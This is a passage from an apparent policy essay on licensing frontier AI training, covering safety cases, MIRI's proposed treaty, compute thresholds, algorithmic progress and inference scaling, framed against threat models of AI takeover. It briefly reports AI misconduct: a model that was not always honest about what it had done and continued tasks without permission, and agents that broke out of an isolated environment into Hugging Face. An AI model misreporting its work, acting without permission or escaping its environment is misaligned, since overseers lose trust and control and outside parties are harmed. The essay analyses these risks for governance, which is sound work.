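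The next part of the application would be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A training licence would require such an argument before the run starts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already applies safety cases to developing a system as well as deploying it, and defines development to include training and fine-tuning.

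OpenAI has gone some way towards this voluntarily. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would cover how the training discourages misbehaviour, how the company isolates the model from outside systems, and how it monitors the model during the run.

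卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure in more detail. Once the training team has written its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Under a licensing law, a public authority would make this decision. This difference is large because OpenAI's executives answer to a company that loses money and time whenever they refuse.

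A licence would also set conditions for the run itself. Under OpenAI's guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, and the company must be ready to pause all affected runs if, for example, a new security flaw undermines the safety case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, and that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. A regulator could write similar limits into a licence, but it would need its own access to the alerts to check whether the company complies.

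By 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) appeared, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. No law requires OpenAI to keep these rules or its competitors to adopt them.

### Proposals in autumn 2026

The most far-reaching American bill of the autumn is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

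The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that also covers systems someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition avoids Hooker's objection to counting FLOP, but developers and officials would have to guess before a run whether the resulting system will be illegal. The new department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, which Barnett's point about copies suggests would be very hard. The bill has little chance in the present Congress and would lapse when it ends in early January 2027.

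Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November outlining legislation, which has not so far become a bill. He opposes a general pause, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him in favour of "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would also require a risk assessment before training. If a government agency decided whether training could go ahead, this would amount to a training licence. Critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* consider the proposal too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

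OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with their own proposal, which would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Pachocki had suggested something similar a week earlier. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. In the meantime, the US government relies on a June 2026 executive order under which developers may share models with it before release, an arrangement that ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary.

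### The MIRI agreement

The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would supervise training and chips.

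| Activity | Rule under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including further training of any model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
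| Research towards more capable general-purpose AI, or research that would weaken verification | Restricted |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the compute at which the EU only asks for notification. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal, although neither was at the frontier in late 2025. They justify the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training compute leads to dangerous capabilities and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. They call their thresholds guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. Heim and Koessler's warning against relying on compute alone applies fully here, but Scher and colleagues would answer that the other measures are available only after a model exists.

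The cluster limit is meant to make secret runs impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough. The limit protects the lower thresholds less, because the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes compulsory, in 18 days and reach the post-training limit in six months. Twenty such clusters, if linked without losing efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. The agreement tries to prevent this by also counting chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work together, and by limiting a cluster's total memory.

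The restriction on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They include it because better algorithms would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more capable each year, until a limit on compute did little to limit capability. Inspectors would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and check that permitted training runs use no new methods. The relevant experts probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands, which makes monitoring them less difficult than it sounds.

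The MIRI agreement would probably do more against a sudden takeover than any other measure in this section if the major powers adopted and enforced it. The MIRI researchers concede that the political will does not exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years until somebody else caught up. The agreement would do less against gradual disempowerment, because it would prevent stronger models but firms could keep handing work to the ones they have.

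The agreement also leaves existing models in use on the assumption that they are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Barnett includes models that greatly accelerate AI research in that category, and recent evidence has weakened the assumption. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, as WPXI reports. That is well short of an intelligence explosion, but a treaty signed today would need to provide for much closer scrutiny of inference than one signed in 2025.

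### Judging a model before it exists

A licence is useful only if the regulator can tell a dangerous run from a safe one in advance. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests this may be difficult even for the developer. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release after internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission. A regulator who judged a licence application by the previous model's record would have expected better results.

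A regulator could reduce this problem by granting licences in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to learn how they behaved. A regulator could likewise license the first tenth of a run, examine the result and then decide about the rest. This replaces one long-range prediction with several shorter ones, though it fails if a dangerous ability appears abruptly between two checks. Government evaluators would also have to work inside the company, at the company's pace.

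An inspector can check some parts of a licence application without relying much on predictions, such as whether the training cluster has an internet connection, who can copy the weights, and whether an alarm stops the run. But whether these precautions are enough depends on how capable the model turns out to be. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had been in an environment that OpenAI considered isolated.

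### One large run or many small improvements

Licensing a single run rests on the assumption that the danger arises in that run. This was roughly true for most of the history of large language models, when pre-training accounted for most of the compute and most of the gain in ability, but it is less true now. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement-learning runs, so one pre-training run may lead to several models that behave very differently. A regulator who approved only the pre-training would have approved all of them without seeing them. This is a good reason to require a safety case before each frontier reinforcement-learning run, as OpenAI suggests.

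Adding up compute across training rounds closes part of the gap. If a developer improves a model in rounds of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no single round reaches 10²⁵, but the total passes it in the third. The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute for this reason, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning. Once a model is above the threshold, a licensing authority still has to decide which updates need a new review. One possible standard comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, under which another company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model above, a third would be 1.2 × 10²⁵. A run a tenth that size could make the model much better at hacking and would not need a new review under this standard.

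Other improvements happen outside any large run. When Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged these projects would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Developers can also improve a system without changing its weights, for example by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. A software intelligence explosion could consist largely of such steps, with thousands of modest experiments before each big run.

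A licensing authority could still delay the large training runs, and that delay might matter a good deal in a race measured in months. To stop the small steps as well, it would have to control research itself, as the MIRI agreement tries to do by tracking human experts. Barnett expects this to become far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

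## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

A training threshold is usually a fixed number, but the compute that a given capability requires keeps falling as model designs, data and training methods improve. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is about a month's work for 100,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, those chips cost $3 billion. Once the requirement has fallen to 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 H100s costing $30 million are enough to reach the capability in the same time. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 / ln g years, or 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.1 years if g is 60.

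| g | Time for the requirement to halve | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | Years until 16 H100s could do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so the last column shows roughly how long the agreement could work if research continued as before. That time depends heavily on g, and researchers' estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten.

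### Why the estimates of g differ

The usual estimate of past algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Its statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post whose author worked on the 2024 study, acknowledges that this could bias the result substantially in either direction. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly reduction runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

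Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with a different problem. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, often become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so:

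g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Taken separately, the three Llama generations give estimates of about 5, 4 and 20, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 50. A small k makes g large, because if compute explains little of the progress, better methods and data must explain the rest.

The highest estimate measures a different quantity, how fast others catch up once somebody has reached a capability. Scher (2025), in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least training compute with which any model had so far reached each of a series of benchmark scores. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and about 60-fold in a weighted average. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B 7.5 months later with about a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to a g of about 40.

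This method is sensitive to unusual models. At one score level, it gave a 30,000-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 a week later with much less compute, a gap nobody attributes to a week of progress in the field. The scores also come from each model's highest reasoning setting, so some of the reduction in training compute is offset by more compute at inference. Scher's best guess is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold fall over the next year, though he expected the benchmark to overstate real progress.

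Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. The Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Scher includes them, since followers will use whatever stronger models they can get. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation cannot produce a capability that no model has yet, so a ban on large runs would also slow the followers by leaving them without stronger models to learn from.

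An Epoch AI author guesses that g is about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Catch-up is the right measure for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities spreading, and planning on the historical figure of 3 would be imprudent.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Other improvements contribute less than another factor of 10, according to published estimates, so the total saving is less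 than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to a few improvements that save more compute as models grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that saving. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving over a decade might be only 20-fold.

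The result relies on a long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 models. The study also leaves out post-training and everything after 2023. If the result holds, however, g depends on the scale of the training run. The compute needed for a capability might fall quickly from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and then more slowly, because the methods that reduced it lose some of their advantage in smaller runs. The times in the table would then be too short.

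Data on small models suggest the opposite. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test in their experiments, may explain why small models improved so much. Many of them train on carefully filtered text or on text that larger models wrote.

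The rate also seems to vary between capabilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. An average g may therefore be a poor guide to progress in hacking or biology, the capabilities a regulator is likely to care about most.

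### More actors and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods. More actors can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the largest developer, gets a better model for the same budget (the performance effect).

If three developers can train models with 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, only the largest can reach a capability that needs 10²⁶ today. If g is 6 and their compute budgets stay the same, the middle developer reaches it in 1.3 years and the smallest in 2.6. By then, the largest developer's budget achieves as much as 10²⁸ FLOP would today. The smallest developer has reached the level that the largest could reach 2.6 years earlier, and the gap in compute between them is still a factor of 100.

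In practice, the leaders' compute budgets also grow. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best early and late models in their data. The methods that all developers share improved only 7.5-fold over the same period. If the largest compute savings appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, better methods would widen the lead further.

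Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so the delay before these models catch up gives some idea of how fast access spreads. In Scher's data, Grok 4 was the first model to score 65 on an index of ten benchmarks, on 9 July 2025. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed that score 82 days later. Its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

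The true lag was probably longer than 82 days. Scher's data omit closed models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate, and one of those may have reached the score before Grok 4. Later developers can also prepare for well-known benchmarks, so equal scores need not mean equal ability in real work. The lag may well have changed since 2025, but MIRI's estimate suggests the same order of magnitude. It estimates that if American frontier development halted, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months, which is less time than most legislatures need to revise a threshold.

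An open release spreads a capability further than the access effect alone, because people who download a model don't need to train it. A training threshold therefore doesn't affect them, however low it is.

### Ways to update a threshold

The most direct fix is to lower the threshold as fast as the requirement falls. If the requirement falls sixfold each year (g = 6), a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has to drop to 4.6 × 10²² within three years to keep covering the same capability. About 45 H100s can perform that much computation in a month, so the rule would apply to university groups and ordinary companies. Barnett points out that a government would also have to monitor smaller clusters, which is harder and more intrusive. He expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

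A threshold tied to the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest run, avoids this growth in paperwork. It is useful for finding new capabilities but almost useless against the spread of old ones, because the threshold rises over time while the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, if g is 6, a capability that sits exactly at the threshold today will need only a thirtieth of the new threshold in a year.

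Capability tests measure dangerous capabilities directly, so they do not become obsolete as compute requirements fall. But somebody has to run and update them, and a full test is possible only after the model exists. Testing every small model would be very expensive, so a regulator could use a method like that of Zhang and colleagues to estimate each year what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute, and set the threshold for testing accordingly. As their result for mathematics shows, the estimate may be out of date for the capabilities that are improving fastest.

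Tests based on revenue or research spending, like those in California's law and Anthropic's proposal, also keep working as algorithms improve, because better methods don't make a company poorer. They are cheap to administer and probably cover whoever reaches a new capability first. But they miss state laboratories with no revenue and small companies that reach the same capability two years later.

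The remaining option is to slow g itself by restricting research, as the MIRI agreement would. This is the most intrusive option, but Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind would be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute might slow g somewhat, since researchers can't easily recognise an improvement that helps only at large scale without running large experiments. The compute threshold would then stay effective for longer. I would not rely on this effect in a treaty, since better data could still keep lowering the compute a capability needs.

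For domestic law, it seems most sensible to combine a spending test or a threshold tied to the frontier, which could cover the leading developers, with capability tests, which could cover smaller developers whose models are close to a known dangerous capability. This combination would not address model weights that are already public.

### When AI speeds up the research

In a sudden takeover, the performance effect at one or two leading companies matters more than access by the companies behind them, and AI could strengthen that effect by raising g. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years after AI research is fully automated, if returns to research stay at their historical level and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, a hundredfold fall in the compute a capability needs would take about three months instead of 2.6 years. A threshold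 reviewed once a year would be far out of date before the next review, so any reductions would have to follow automatically from a formula in the law.

Scale could prevent this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the point with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more training compute. If this formula were roughly accurate, a limit on training compute would restrain even a company with millions of automated researchers, but nobody knows how accurate it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress, mainly in running models, is the largest source of uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would occur.

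Measuring g as it changes would help. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress from benchmark results within two to three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Benchmarks of released models would also miss a system that a company keeps for internal use. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report their efficiency improvements to the government, which could reveal an acceleration before any new product does.

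### Slower threats and more actors

Gradual disempowerment depends much less on who trains the strongest model. A firm that wants to replace its accountants needs a model that is good enough and cheap. Falling compute requirements increase the number of companies that can supply one, and inference prices are falling too. A compute threshold low enough to affect this market would cover much ordinary business software, so keeping the threshold up to date helps much less here than in the sudden case.

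In the multipolar case, the access effect determines how long the leading states have to reach an agreement before more parties need to sign it. A state with only a tenth of the leader's training compute reaches the same capability 2.1 years later if g is 3, 1.3 years later if g is 6, and seven months later if g is 60. Distillation or a published model can shorten the delay further. The leader still tends to encounter each dangerous capability first, so governments that test its models can learn roughly what other states will soon be able to do, and can use the delay to patch software or strengthen biological defences.

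## How running a model longer can replace training compute

Inference scaling lets a trained model use more compute on each task. Like better algorithms, it is a way to reach a given capability with less training compute. Training compute thresholds don't count this extra compute, so a model below the threshold may perform like one above it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel inference scaling. In the sequential form, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers and can correct its own mistakes as it goes. Extra reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in late 2024, to do this well. In the parallel form, the model attempts the same task many times, and a test or a vote selects the answer.

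If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that has to pass a set of tests and hard for a business plan. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that each tenfold increase in attempts often raised the share of problems solved by about the same amount, up to 10,000 times as many attempts.

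### The trade-off curve

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training compute such methods can replace. They looked at five techniques and plotted the combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance. For example, AlphaCode writes many candidate programs and filters them. A version with a tenth of the training compute could match it by using about 30 times more inference. The exchange rate depends on the task:

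| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts, such as coding problems and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

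Running a model longer can replace training compute only over a limited range. In experiments with the board game Hex, the tradeoff disappeared as the AI players approached perfect play. Combining techniques brings limited gains because they often interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that extra inference beats extra training only when the task is easy enough and there is a good way to judge the answers.

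The estimates predate reasoning models. A model that reasons at length already uses inference compute in place of some training compute, so there is probably less to gain from running it even longer.

### Ord's argument about deployment

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that inference scaling threatens training thresholds in two ways. The first concerns inference at deployment, when people use the finished model. As a rule of thumb, with everything in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), he suggests:

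effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference would then perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is above every threshold now in law. Few people could afford this for everyday use, so Ord expects the threat to start with a small number of important tasks.

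The example looks optimistic next to the earlier estimates, in which cutting training compute by more than a factor of 100 usually requires answers that are easy to check. Ord acknowledges that many techniques eventually stop benefiting from more compute. But he notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, so the limit was rising quickly.

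In his first essay, Ord said that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. By October 2025 he had softened his conclusion, saying in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that inference scaling complicates the approach. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, and they will probably remain the most capable.

### What the test results show

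Longer reasoning clearly contributed a lot to the gains of the first reasoning models. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher, and 28 of those points came from longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and it doesn't show whether a small model can catch up with a large one.

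*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a MIRI fellowship, examines how running a model longer can replace training compute. It uses published test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, and estimates of training compute, mainly from Epoch AI. The tests cover science questions, competition mathematics, a broad expert exam and reasoning over long texts. For each test, the analysis sorts the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best scores in each band. It then repeats this for models grouped by training compute and by half-year of release.

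Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more of them before their scores levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget, which suggests that a training threshold still limits what a model can do. However, models with more training compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. The data were too sparse to separate these effects, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from better algorithms.

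The post overstates one of its main figures. To score 70% on the science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

Each token also takes less compute on a smaller model. If a developer cuts parameters and training data by the same factor, a tenth of the training compute gives a model √10, or about 3.2, times smaller. Using 14 times more tokens then takes only 4.5 times more inference compute. The saving can be smaller in practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about a ninth of the training compute of gpt-oss-120b but uses only 1.4 times fewer parameters for each token. At that ratio, 14 times more tokens would take about 10 times more inference compute.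 In both cases, replacing training with inference seems to take less compute than the post suggests, at least for this score on this test.

Using less training compute and running the model longer is especially attractive to someone with few tasks. Take the hypothetical model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training and answers of 1,000 tokens. A model with a tenth of the training compute saves 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start and, if it needs 14 times as many tokens, uses about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more for each answer. The extra compute cancels the saving after nearly 8 billion answers. A popular chatbot would give that many in about a week, but a group that wants help with one cyberattack would need far fewer and so would use less compute overall.

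How well inference can replace training also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that gpt-oss-120b gained about five times more from additional tokens than gpt-oss-20b on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a customer-service test. The larger model's advantage was mostly on harder tests, so inference may be a poor substitute for training in the work that worries regulators most.

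The plateaus are less certain than they look. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested frontier models with between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget. When the text grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. In the main tests, it could submit up to 999 answers. Scores in hacking, mathematics and some other fields kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, and newer models generally scored higher when given large budgets.

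McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or from poor handling of long texts. Ruiloba Portilla's data come from ordinary test runs without repeated attempts, so they may understate what inference can do. But in some of the institute's tests, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. A hacker often gets this feedback without extra work, but a scientist with a new theory doesn't. The institute also tested only models at or near the frontier, so its results don't show that a small model could match a large one.

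Even the largest of these budgets, 100 million tokens, would be hard for a regulator to notice. It takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on the hypothetical model, which is 1/500,000 of the European training threshold. One H100 could perform that much computation in 14 hours at the speed assumed earlier for training.

### Fewer copies and less valuable weights

Inference scaling could also make AI safer in some ways. Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. If each copy needs 100 times more inference compute, the company can run only a hundredth as many. Chan and colleagues think one developer could run millions of automated researchers. A hundredfold reduction would leave tens of thousands, which is still more than any AI company employs. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give governments and safety researchers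 time to study them before they spread.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a project that takes a person 100 hours will naturally take an AI more tokens than a one-hour project. If the AI's cost rises only in proportion to the human's, the AI is as competitive as before, and its developer's compute can replace the same number of human workers. That number falls only if the AI's cost rises relative to the cost of human labour.

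Stolen weights would also be worth less, because a thief who wants to serve millions of users still has to pay for the inference. This matters most in Ord's scenario where training compute stops growing while inference increases a hundredfold. Training compute has kept growing so far, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so stealing the weights still saves the thief a larger training bill each year. Ord makes an exception for thieves who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling increases the number of models that could help them. Open-weight models would likewise become less useful to large businesses, but not much safer in the hands of a small group.

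### Inference as a source of training data

Ord's second argument is about inference during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time about many problems, keep the best answers and train a new model to produce them directly. The new model is the same size but needs less thinking to perform as well. If it also thinks for a long time, it may find even better answers, which the developer can use to train a third model. Researchers call this process iterated distillation and amplification.

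DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this method to learn the board game Go. In each round, the current model played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. After 40 days, the system had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

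It is unclear how far this would work for language models. Essays and business decisions can't be scored as reliably as a game of Go, where the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming are better suited because a computer can check many of the answers. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory appeared to have used the full loop successfully with language models, although OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

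Ruiloba Portilla considers the second argument stronger than the first but has only circumstantial evidence for it. Developers increasingly train small models on large amounts of data, which makes inference cheap and training data easier to generate. But they would do this anyway to serve customers at lower cost. There is also some recent evidence against the argument. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens that included no text generated by language models, and Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data is not replacing real data in pre-training. Neither rules out Ord's loop, which could take place in post-training.

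### Distillation and the price of a fixed capability

Ordinary distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one, also turns inference into training data. The developer pays once for the stronger model's outputs and the training, and every later use is cheaper. The smaller model can stay far below a training threshold even if its teacher was far above it. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do better on tests than in other work, and that below some size a model probably can't be a good general agent however well it is taught.

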